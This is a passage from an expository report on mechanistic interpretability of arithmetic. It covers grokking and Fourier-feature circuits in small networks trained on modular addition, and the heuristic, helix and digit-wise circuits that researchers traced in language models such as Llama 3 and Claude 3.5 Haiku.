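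This is computation in the sense used here, since the network uses the same steps for all 12,769 sums, but it begins with a lookup. The network has to store the position of each of the 113 numbers on the five circles, which takes 1,130 coordinates, and it needs another 1,130 constants to score the candidates. It can therefore handle pairs of these numbers that it wasn't trained on, which is all that the tests for grokking require. A 114th number would have no stored position, so the network would have no way to handle it.

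### The procedure forms before test accuracy rises

After identifying the five frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues measured how much it had relied on them at each point in training. One measure removes those frequencies from the scores and checks how badly the network then does on its training examples. A network that relies on stored answers should still do fairly well, because those answers are spread over all the frequencies. The other measure keeps only the five frequencies.

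For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized and did not use the five frequencies it later relied on. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but removing those frequencies did more and more damage to the training answers, so the network was already switching from stored answers to the procedure. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the remaining stored answers.

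The lag probably occurs because stored answers also affect the scores for pairs the network never saw, where they favor arbitrary candidates. The procedure has to outweigh this effect before its answer scores highest. For about 8,000 epochs, a test on new examples would therefore not have detected the procedure that was forming.

These measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on the frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

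### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why a network would abandon stored answers that already give perfect training accuracy. The usual loss keeps falling after the last training error is gone, because the network can still lower it by becoming more confident, which means raising the scores of the right answers. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore favors whichever circuit produces high scores from small weights, a property the paper calls efficiency.

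Each additional training example makes a memorizing circuit less efficient, because the circuit has one more answer to store. A circuit that carries out the rule already handles the new example, so its efficiency stays the same. Memorizing is more efficient with very few examples and the rule is more efficient with many, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Grokking happens above that size if the rule is also slower to learn. The network then memorizes first and later shifts to using the rule.

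To check that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two circuits whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The simulation produced the delayed jump in test accuracy when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. The delay disappeared without the difference in speed, and the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient. Both circuits were fixed lookup tables, one of which also contained the correct test answers. The simulation therefore explains the timing of grokking but not how a network develops a procedure.

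The researchers then tested their account on transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of their scores came from the trigonometric procedure. As the dataset grew, only the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, although both kinds varied a good deal between random starting points.

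Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that had already generalized would lose the rule if it continued training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorizing would again be more efficient. They trained networks on the full table until they were perfect, then continued on a small part of it. Test accuracy stayed high when the part was large enough and fell to nearly zero when it was not, with a sharp transition between the two. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on final accuracy. They named this loss of the rule "ungrokking". The smaller dataset was a subset of the same correct sums, so nothing in it contradicted the rule. A network can therefore lose a working procedure simply because further training no longer requires it, and a test run before that training would not reveal this.

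Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent, and many others stayed in that middling range for millions of epochs before improving. The account is compatible with such mixtures but doesn't strictly imply them, so this evidence is weaker.

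The main gap in the account is that it relies on weight decay, while the network in Power and colleagues' most dramatic example, which took nearly a million steps, trained without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends slightly toward small weights, which would act in the same direction. They may be right, but their experiments don't test this.

### How long the transition takes and how large the network must be

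Two studies from 2026 measured the transition more systematically. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks of MLP layers with 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. For these, the number of steps was roughly proportional to

H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

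where H is the width of the network, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made the network generalize about four times as fast, while doubling its width made it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

Kataria's result should not be extended to much smaller datasets. The smallest training set was 30 percent of the table, whereas Varma and colleagues found that the critical size for addition, below which no amount of training should produce generalization, was under 12 percent. Nearly all of Kataria's runs generalized at a weight decay of 1 or more, and fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. This is a milder effect than the sharp boundary Kataria describes at about 1, below which generalization is "structurally suppressed". Only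 half of the 384 settings had a weight decay of 1 or more, so at least 105 of the 297 successful runs were below that boundary. Each setting had only one run, and some of the failures might have generalized with more time.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes, mainly on modular division, and found that what they learned depended on their size. The smallest learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay, and still larger ones grokked, memorizing the examples first and learning the rule later.

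Many networks in the middle group had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set, but they memorized slowly. Song and Ye measured capacity with random labels, as the studies of bits per parameter did. They also timed how long each size of network took to fit a set of random labels as large as the training set, and how long it took to learn division. Larger networks did both faster, but memorizing sped up more. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing became the faster of the two. Across ten moduli, the sizes at which the two times crossed came in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking began, although grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent smaller than the crossing.

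Song and Ye extrapolated their timings to predict that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168 (with a margin of error from 149 to 193), because with so much data networks would always learn the rule before memorizing the examples. In their tests, a few cases remained at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199, so the prediction was roughly right.

In these results, the number of weights a solution needs affects where training ends up, but how quickly the network learns each solution determines what it does in the meantime. Training may stop before the network has switched to the solution that needs fewer weights. The exact numbers probably don't transfer between setups. In Song and Ye's transformers, doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the time needed to generalize, a much larger effect than Kataria found for width.

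### Clock and Pizza

Networks that learn the same rule may carry it out in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers that learned addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which mixes the two numbers the same way whatever they are. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The paper concludes that the first used the rotation procedure described above, which it calls the Clock, and that the second used a different procedure, which it calls the Pizza.

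The Clock multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles. The Pizza just averages the two points on the circle. The first coordinate of the average is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2)

and the second is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center whose direction depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in. How far the midpoint lies from the center depends on a − b, and this distance affects the score:

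Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In the earlier modulo 7 example, with the same three frequencies, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The Clock formula gives this answer a score of 3 for both sums, while the Pizza formula gives it 3 for 1 + 1 but only 1.75 for 5 + 4. Both procedures answer both sums correctly, so a test of accuracy could not distinguish them.

Clock and Pizza networks behave differently when their embeddings are reduced to fewer circles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network needs other circles, on which such pairs are not opposite, to tell these sums apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely at certain values of a −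 b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, while the ordinary network was perfect. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On an isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, both in hundreds of newly trained networks and in models that Zhong and colleagues had published. Before the nonlinear step, each neuron's value was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. The two waves were nearly aligned in both kinds of network, and a short derivation shows that when they are aligned, the group represents each pair as a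 point on the Pizza's disc. The supposed Clock networks had the disc too, and their neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several partial clues together identify a number.

The evidence for a shared representation in the MLP layer is strong because it covers far more networks. But Zhong and colleagues also measured the final scores, which clearly differed between their two example networks. The two networks could be described as using different algorithms or two versions of the same one, depending on how detailed the description is.

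### Rules with wrong labels

In the experiments described so far, the network either stores answers or replaces them with the rule. Natural data often require a network to learn a rule and also store some answers, as in the Rules-and-Facts model. Researchers can create this situation by mislabeling some training examples, which the network can only memorize.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. At 80 percent, only about 1,280 of some 6,400 examples are correct. The rule is still present in the data because the wrong labels are spread over 112 values with no common pattern. Wide networks fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new sums. The researchers then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The filtered network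 answered new sums almost perfectly, while the removed part on its own mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

The rule was very probably in the network before filtering, but the stored labels hid it, so wrong answers can mislead about what a network has learned, just as right ones can. Keeping one frequency per neuron does impose a wave on the weights, but computing the rule also requires the waves for the two inputs and the output to line up in a particular way. The filter leaves their alignment as training set it, and in the networks where the researchers checked, that alignment matched the known solution.

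Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the exceptions by choosing whole neurons. They ranked the neurons by importance and looked for the group that did best on new sums and the group that best preserved the wrong labels. In wide networks these groups did not overlap, but the group chosen for the rule recovered far less of it than the filter did. Filtering that group afterwards did not close the gap. The rule was spread across the whole network, including neurons that mostly stored wrong labels. Separating the rule from the exceptions required knowing beforehand that the rule consisted of waves, and for other tasks the form of the rule is rarely known in advance.

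How much a network keeps of its memorized answers and of the rule depends on weight decay. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks with a tenth of the labels wrong. With no weight decay, a network fitted every training label but got no new sums right. With a decay of 0.0001, it got nearly all new sums right and still fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and forgot the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

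Wang and colleagues also propose a reason why training produces waves. If a is fixed, addition pairs each b with a label shifted by a. This shift changes only a wave's phase, so early in training each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others. The frequency with the best random start grows large first and dominates. Weight decay removes neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. The derivation assumes small initial weights and covers only early training, but it derives the waves from the data, unlike the work on finished networks.

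A network can also memorize exceptions by building on the steps it uses to compute the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with 5 percent of the answers wrong in every digit. Here the network learned the rule first. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for almost all of the mislabeled sums, although it had only ever seen wrong answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers after about step 5,000.

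This reverses the order found in grokking. Song and Ye's timings suggest that the outcome depends on whether memorizing or finding the rule is faster. Du and colleagues' network may have found the rule faster because it had plenty of correct examples and read numbers digit by digit, so different sums had digits in common.

After the network had memorized the mislabeled sums, it still computed their correct answers. Du and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction. On these sums, one middle layer favored the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized one only about a tenth of the time. The final layer then switched to the memorized digit almost every time.

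A second task tested whether the exceptions depend on these steps. The network learned facts such as that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some of the training answers were again wrong. When the researchers erased the information about the intermediate person (Drew, in this example) from the residual stream, the network got worse at reproducing the wrong answers as well as the correct ones, though the wrong answers were affected less. This suggests that the network used the intermediate person at least partly to produce the wrong answers, rather than storing them only with the question as a whole.

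In the addition network, Du and colleagues traced some exceptions to individual neurons. One neuron responded to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Its value for 3536 + 4028 (7564) was 2.07 before the network memorized the wrong answer, 6108, and 0.18 afterward. Its response to other sums barely changed. Restoring the MLP neurons' earlier values removed many of the exceptions, but the network could still add.

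The researchers conclude that the network does not use a lookup mechanism for the exceptions, meaning that no single key retrieves each wrong answer. Their evidence is that disabling an important attention head weakened the memorized answers without eliminating them. The exceptions are still lookups under this report's broader definition, and storage spread over many weights is to be expected from the theory of associative memory. The experiment also shows that the key to a stored answer can include the results of a procedure, so changing the procedure could disturb answers that seem to be stored separately.

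### From small networks to language models

The long delay is probably the result that carries over least, because it requires a network to see a small dataset many times and disappears with enough data. Grokking does occur outside symbolic arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it, along with Fourier features, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, but they had to induce it, and Varma and colleagues attribute it in those cases to very large initial weights. Liu and colleagues could also make it disappear from arithmetic tasks.

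Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in language models too, but with less sharp transitions. Modular addition has one cluster of memorizing circuits and one of general circuits, with nothing in between. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and a heuristic that works for some inputs can be useful long before a complete rule is. If language models do have critical dataset sizes, each skill should have its own. A model could then have a procedure for sums common in its training text but only stored answers for a rare kind of calculation. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies measured a critical size for a skill inside a large model.

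Evidence from the training of actual language models is indirect. Varma and colleagues point to an abrupt change during training that earlier researchers traced to induction heads. These are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The change shows that a general mechanism can form quite suddenly, but not that it replaces stored answers. Song and Ye cite an earlier finding that larger language models memorize their training text faster, which agrees with their own timings. Du and colleagues cite work on reasoning in large models in which accuracy on training examples, measured before the model had memorized them, predicted accuracy on new ones. Each of these results matches part of what was found in small networks, but none follows a single skill in a large model from stored answers to a procedure.

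The methods are also harder to apply to pretrained language models. Nanda and colleagues knew the exact rule, had every possible input and studied a network trained only on that task. Liu and Lu's filter worked because they knew what form the rule would take. Pretrained language models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other things. Like the small networks, they represent numbers with Fourier features, but finding such features does not show that a model adds by rotation.

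## How language models do arithmetic: evidence from circuits

A language model can write out a calculation step by step, or it can give the answer straight away, doing all the computation in a single pass through its layers. One-step arithmetic is convenient to study because researchers can generate every problem in a range and know every answer. The models in the circuit studies below date from 2021 to 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models.

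### 226 − 68 in Llama 3 8B

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) looked for the arithmetic circuit in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Its running example is "226 − 68 =", which the model completes with 158. Llama 3 reads any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer has one. The model therefore can't write out the answer one digit at a time.

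Researchers used activation patching to find the circuit. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer, at one position, with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 much less likely or 38 much more likely, the component mattered. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 problems that the model answered correctly.

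In this circuit, the first MLP layer adds information to each number's vector. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, for example, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. A linear probe could accurately read the right answer only at the last position from layer 16 of 32 onward.

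The researchers then tested whether the circuit was enough by replacing everything outside it with average activations and measuring how highly the model still scored the right answer. They call this measure faithfulness, and scale it so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. The circuit averaged 0.96, with 0.98 for subtraction, 0.97 for addition, 0.96 for division and 0.90 for multiplication. Multiplication also needed 20 attention heads, compared with 6 for each of the other operations. Faithfulness measures scores on problems the full model gets right, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit answers 96 percent of problems correctly. The high average is also less surprising than it sounds, because this version of the circuit includes every MLP layer.

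The researchers patched individual neurons and ranked them by their effect. For each operation, faithfulness stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, some 1.5 percent of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. They treated each neuron as a key-value pair whose key detects a pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. The patterns fell into five types:

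| Type of heuristic | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Range | A result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An even first number |
| Digit pattern | A number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | A result of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the scores of answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, and often supply information to later neurons.

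Many weak rules can together produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose that some neurons favor results from 150 to 180, some favor results that end in 8, and some favor results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has all three properties, so it gets the highest total score even if no single neuron favors it strongly.

An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the problems that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems the heuristic covers. The match rate is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers defined the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and most types come in many versions. They acknowledge that the model may not use human categories.

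Switching neurons off provides stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers disabled all the neurons for a single heuristic, such as one that applies when the first number is even. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The drop was not larger partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

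In another experiment, the researchers identified the heuristics that should apply to a given problem and disabled the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons, chosen at random, from heuristics that should not apply. The neurons' heuristic labels therefore predict which problems each neuron matters for.

When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more neurons whose heuristics matched the problem, on average. Having too few heuristics therefore probably doesn't explain the errors. On the problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons together raised the right answer's score slightly less, because some failed to respond when they should have or raised it too little. This difference was small, so it is at best a partial explanation.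 Still, the comparison suggests that a list of a model's heuristics would not be enough to predict which problems it gets wrong.

### Neither an algorithm nor memorization

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". A robust algorithm here is a method that works for all numbers, like the column method taught in schools. The models instead use many separate rules, each covering only some problems. The important neurons respond to patterns that many problems share, so the models don't store each answer separately either.

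The evidence against a table of stored answers comes from what the neurons respond to and from the effects of disabling them, not from how few neurons there are. There are about 90,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, and each answer takes about 9 bits, so the whole table needs less than a million bits. The 3,200 neurons for addition have about 39 million weights. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in smaller models, they could hold the table many times over.

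Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, as a rule replaces stored answers in grokking. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training to the final step, 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at every stage disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so they found no sign of a competing method. However, the copy from step 23,000 was the earliest that did arithmetic well, and the model may have answered easy problems in some other way before then.

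### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximate copy made of 30 million features, each usually inactive and often easier to label than a neuron. They traced how the features influence one another on the way to an answer, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

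"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for adding 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

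Neither path has an explicit carry. In column addition, 6 + 9 produces a carry that turns 8 tens into 9. The model's estimate is of the whole sum, so it already includes what the last digits contribute. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer for the last digit to determine the exact sum.

The lookup-table features work like the one-digit addition table of the IBM 1620. Features for particular pairs of digits are useful because a simple unit cannot respond to every sum that ends in 5 and no others. Such a unit adds up a contribution from each number and responds if the total is above a threshold. If it responded to both 6 + 9 and 2 + 3, it would also respond to at least one of 6 + 3 and 2 + 9, because those sums use the same four contributions, yet neither ends in 5. A model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the results in a later layer.

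Experiments on the original model mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The experiments support the division into two paths better than they support any explanation of the particular digits. The 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, but when the researchers suppressed the 9 in 59, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

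The lookup-table features also respond in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements. One period in the table began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

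A lookup can also supply an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9. But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27. The model thus looks up single digits and computes larger results from them.

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features that produced 95 were the same as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. So asking a model how it calculates is not a reliable way to find out.

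Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. Even in those cases, the method captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified procedure. The analysis starts from the vectors that represent numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models correctly added two numbers from 0 to 99 in 80.5, 77.2 and 98 percent of cases, respectively.

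They found that a short formula captures most of what the models use to add. It describes a number a by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circles are Fourier features, like those in the small networks that learned modular addition.

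For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle gives the last digit. 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths, which add up to one and a half turns, the position of 5. The period-2 circle indicates that the sum is odd, since one number is even and the other is odd. The line and the period-100 circle indicate the sum's approximate size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths provide the same kinds of information.

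To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced the vector for its first number with one for a different number. They then measured how much the score of the new right answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the model's own vector for the new number, by 7.21 with a vector rebuilt from the helix formula, and by 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the vectors that had as many dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain why it works.

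In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80 percent of the sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock procedure, which adds numbers by rotation. However, they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which is where the Clock differs from the Pizza. Their experiments therefore show that the models represent the sum on circles, but not how they compute it. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. For multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division by 5 and simple equations, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably also use something else.

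### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that models calculate the units, tens and hundreds digits with separate groups of neurons. This is easy to imagine in a model that reads one digit at a time, but they also found it in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which read "347" as a single token.

They looked for neurons that respond similarly to all sums with the same digits in one place. For example, the units digits in 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 are all 7 and 1. They then copied the activations of one group of these neurons from one sum to another. The sum 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. When they copied the units group's activations from the second sum into the first, the model output 573, with the 5 and 7 from the first sum and the 3 from the second.

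In Llama 3 8B, this produced the expected answer in 51 percent of additions for the units group, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. Other mixtures of digits usually became only slightly more likely. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent, so the identified groups probably leave out much of what that model uses to add.

The groups are also large, averaging about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found 1.5 percent sufficient. The main experiments used only sums without carries, where each digit of the correct answer depends on a single column. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but a carry makes one digit depend on the columns to its right, so some information must pass between the groups or come from elsewhere.

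### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined in detail the addition module that Llama 3.1 8B uses for both numbers and months. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so one might expect it to answer by moving six steps around that circle.

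To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in the layer 18 MLP, at the last position. The circle of months can be found at that position only from layer 22 onward, after the addition.

Patching between tasks is the strongest evidence for this. The researchers found the small part of the residual stream that carries the result and copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, the transfer worked at least 40 percent of the time.

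They then copied in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary sums. Copying from "six months after August" gave 14, not 2. Across all the questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time and never named a month. The extra 100 may appear because the model does not need the hundreds place for months. Sums of 3 and 15 also remained distinct, although both lead to March. This would be hard to explain if the model stored a month for each question or worked on a 12-month circle.

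The addition relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86 percent, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

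The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle. For example, two neurons compute whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, neighboring answers became more likely. Small periods help distinguish the right answer from its neighbors, as they do in the networks that learned modular addition.

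The model sometimes computed the right sum but named the wrong month. For example, it gave the wrong answer for "twenty months after October", which is June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate results from such failed questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. A test of the final answers alone would not show that the addition had worked.

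Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model converts a sum into a month. The model may use a lookup that covers only some sums. It did poorly when the researchers asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it probably has no general procedure for remainders to use here. The researchers studied only one model and only addition questions.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Researchers often present these accounts as rivals, though several of the studies examined the same models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts heuristic neurons with "a single coherent algorithm", and Baeumel and colleagues argue that models calculate "not merely through heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both analyzed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that attention heads bring the numbers to the last position and MLP layers then compute the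 answer.

Many of the neurons would fit both descriptions. If a neuron's response rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 10, and the neuron is active only near the peak, a plot of its activity over all pairs of numbers will look like a heuristic for sums that end in a certain digit. A neuron with a period of 2 will look like a heuristic for even or odd sums, and one with a long period will look like a heuristic for a range of sums. The digit circuits could be another way of grouping the same neurons, since the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 together determine the last digit. No one has tested this directly.

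The reported circuit sizes don't clearly conflict either, because the papers chose neurons differently. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with a digit, which includes neurons that may not be necessary for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they affected the answer, which gives a much shorter list.

A more substantial disagreement is about whether the model forms a sum that later layers use. A bag of independent rules wouldn't need one, because each rule could read the two numbers and support certain answers by itself. Nikankin and colleagues' plots can't settle the question, because a neuron that responds to sums near 160 looks the same whether it computes the sum or reads one computed by earlier neurons. The patching between months and numbers is better evidence and strongly suggests that Llama 3.1 8B does form a sum. If so, the model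 is computing in the sense used here, because it produces an intermediate value that affects the answer and uses the same neurons for several kinds of question.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for a method that works on all numbers, and none of these models has been shown to have one. Each relies on stored vectors for the numbers in its input. Calling this a procedure does not imply that it is reliable, and GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

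There is less evidence of a unified procedure for other operations. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 top-ranked neurons in each layer for addition and subtraction, and found that only 9 to 20 percent overlapped, depending on the digit. The helix fits multiplication poorly. Of these researchers, only Nikankin and colleagues have mapped circuits for multiplication and division in detail, and the bag of heuristics is still the best available account of those two operations. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports similar circuits for problems written in numerals and in words, so circuits seem to depend more on the operation than on how a problem is written.

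### What the accounts predict about mistakes

If these accounts are right, models should make recognizable kinds of mistakes. The following expectations are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Stored whole answers | The answer to some other problem |
| Bag of heuristics | An answer that shares some properties with the right one |
| Size estimate and last digit | An answer that is off by 10, or close but with the wrong last digit |
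| Positions on circles | An answer that is right on some circles and wrong on others |
| A circuit for each digit | One wrong digit among correct ones |
| Addition followed by conversion | The right sum but the wrong month |

Longer sums add the problem of carries. A model writes the highest digits of its answer first, so it has to know whether a carry will reach them before it has written the digits to their right. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. For a given column, this quantity is

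Φ = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + s₃/1,000 + …

where s₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, s₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 347 + 285, Φ is 12/10 + 12/100 = 1.32, so the carry is 1.

Suppose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and let δ be the part of Φ after the decimal point. The chances of a wrong carry are then

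P(carry too low) = Q(δ/σ)

P(carry too high) = Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.1, the carry in 347 + 285 would go wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts. But for the first column of 55555 + 44445, Φ is exactly 1, and for 55555 + 44444 it is 0.9999. The model would get the carry wrong about half the time in both.

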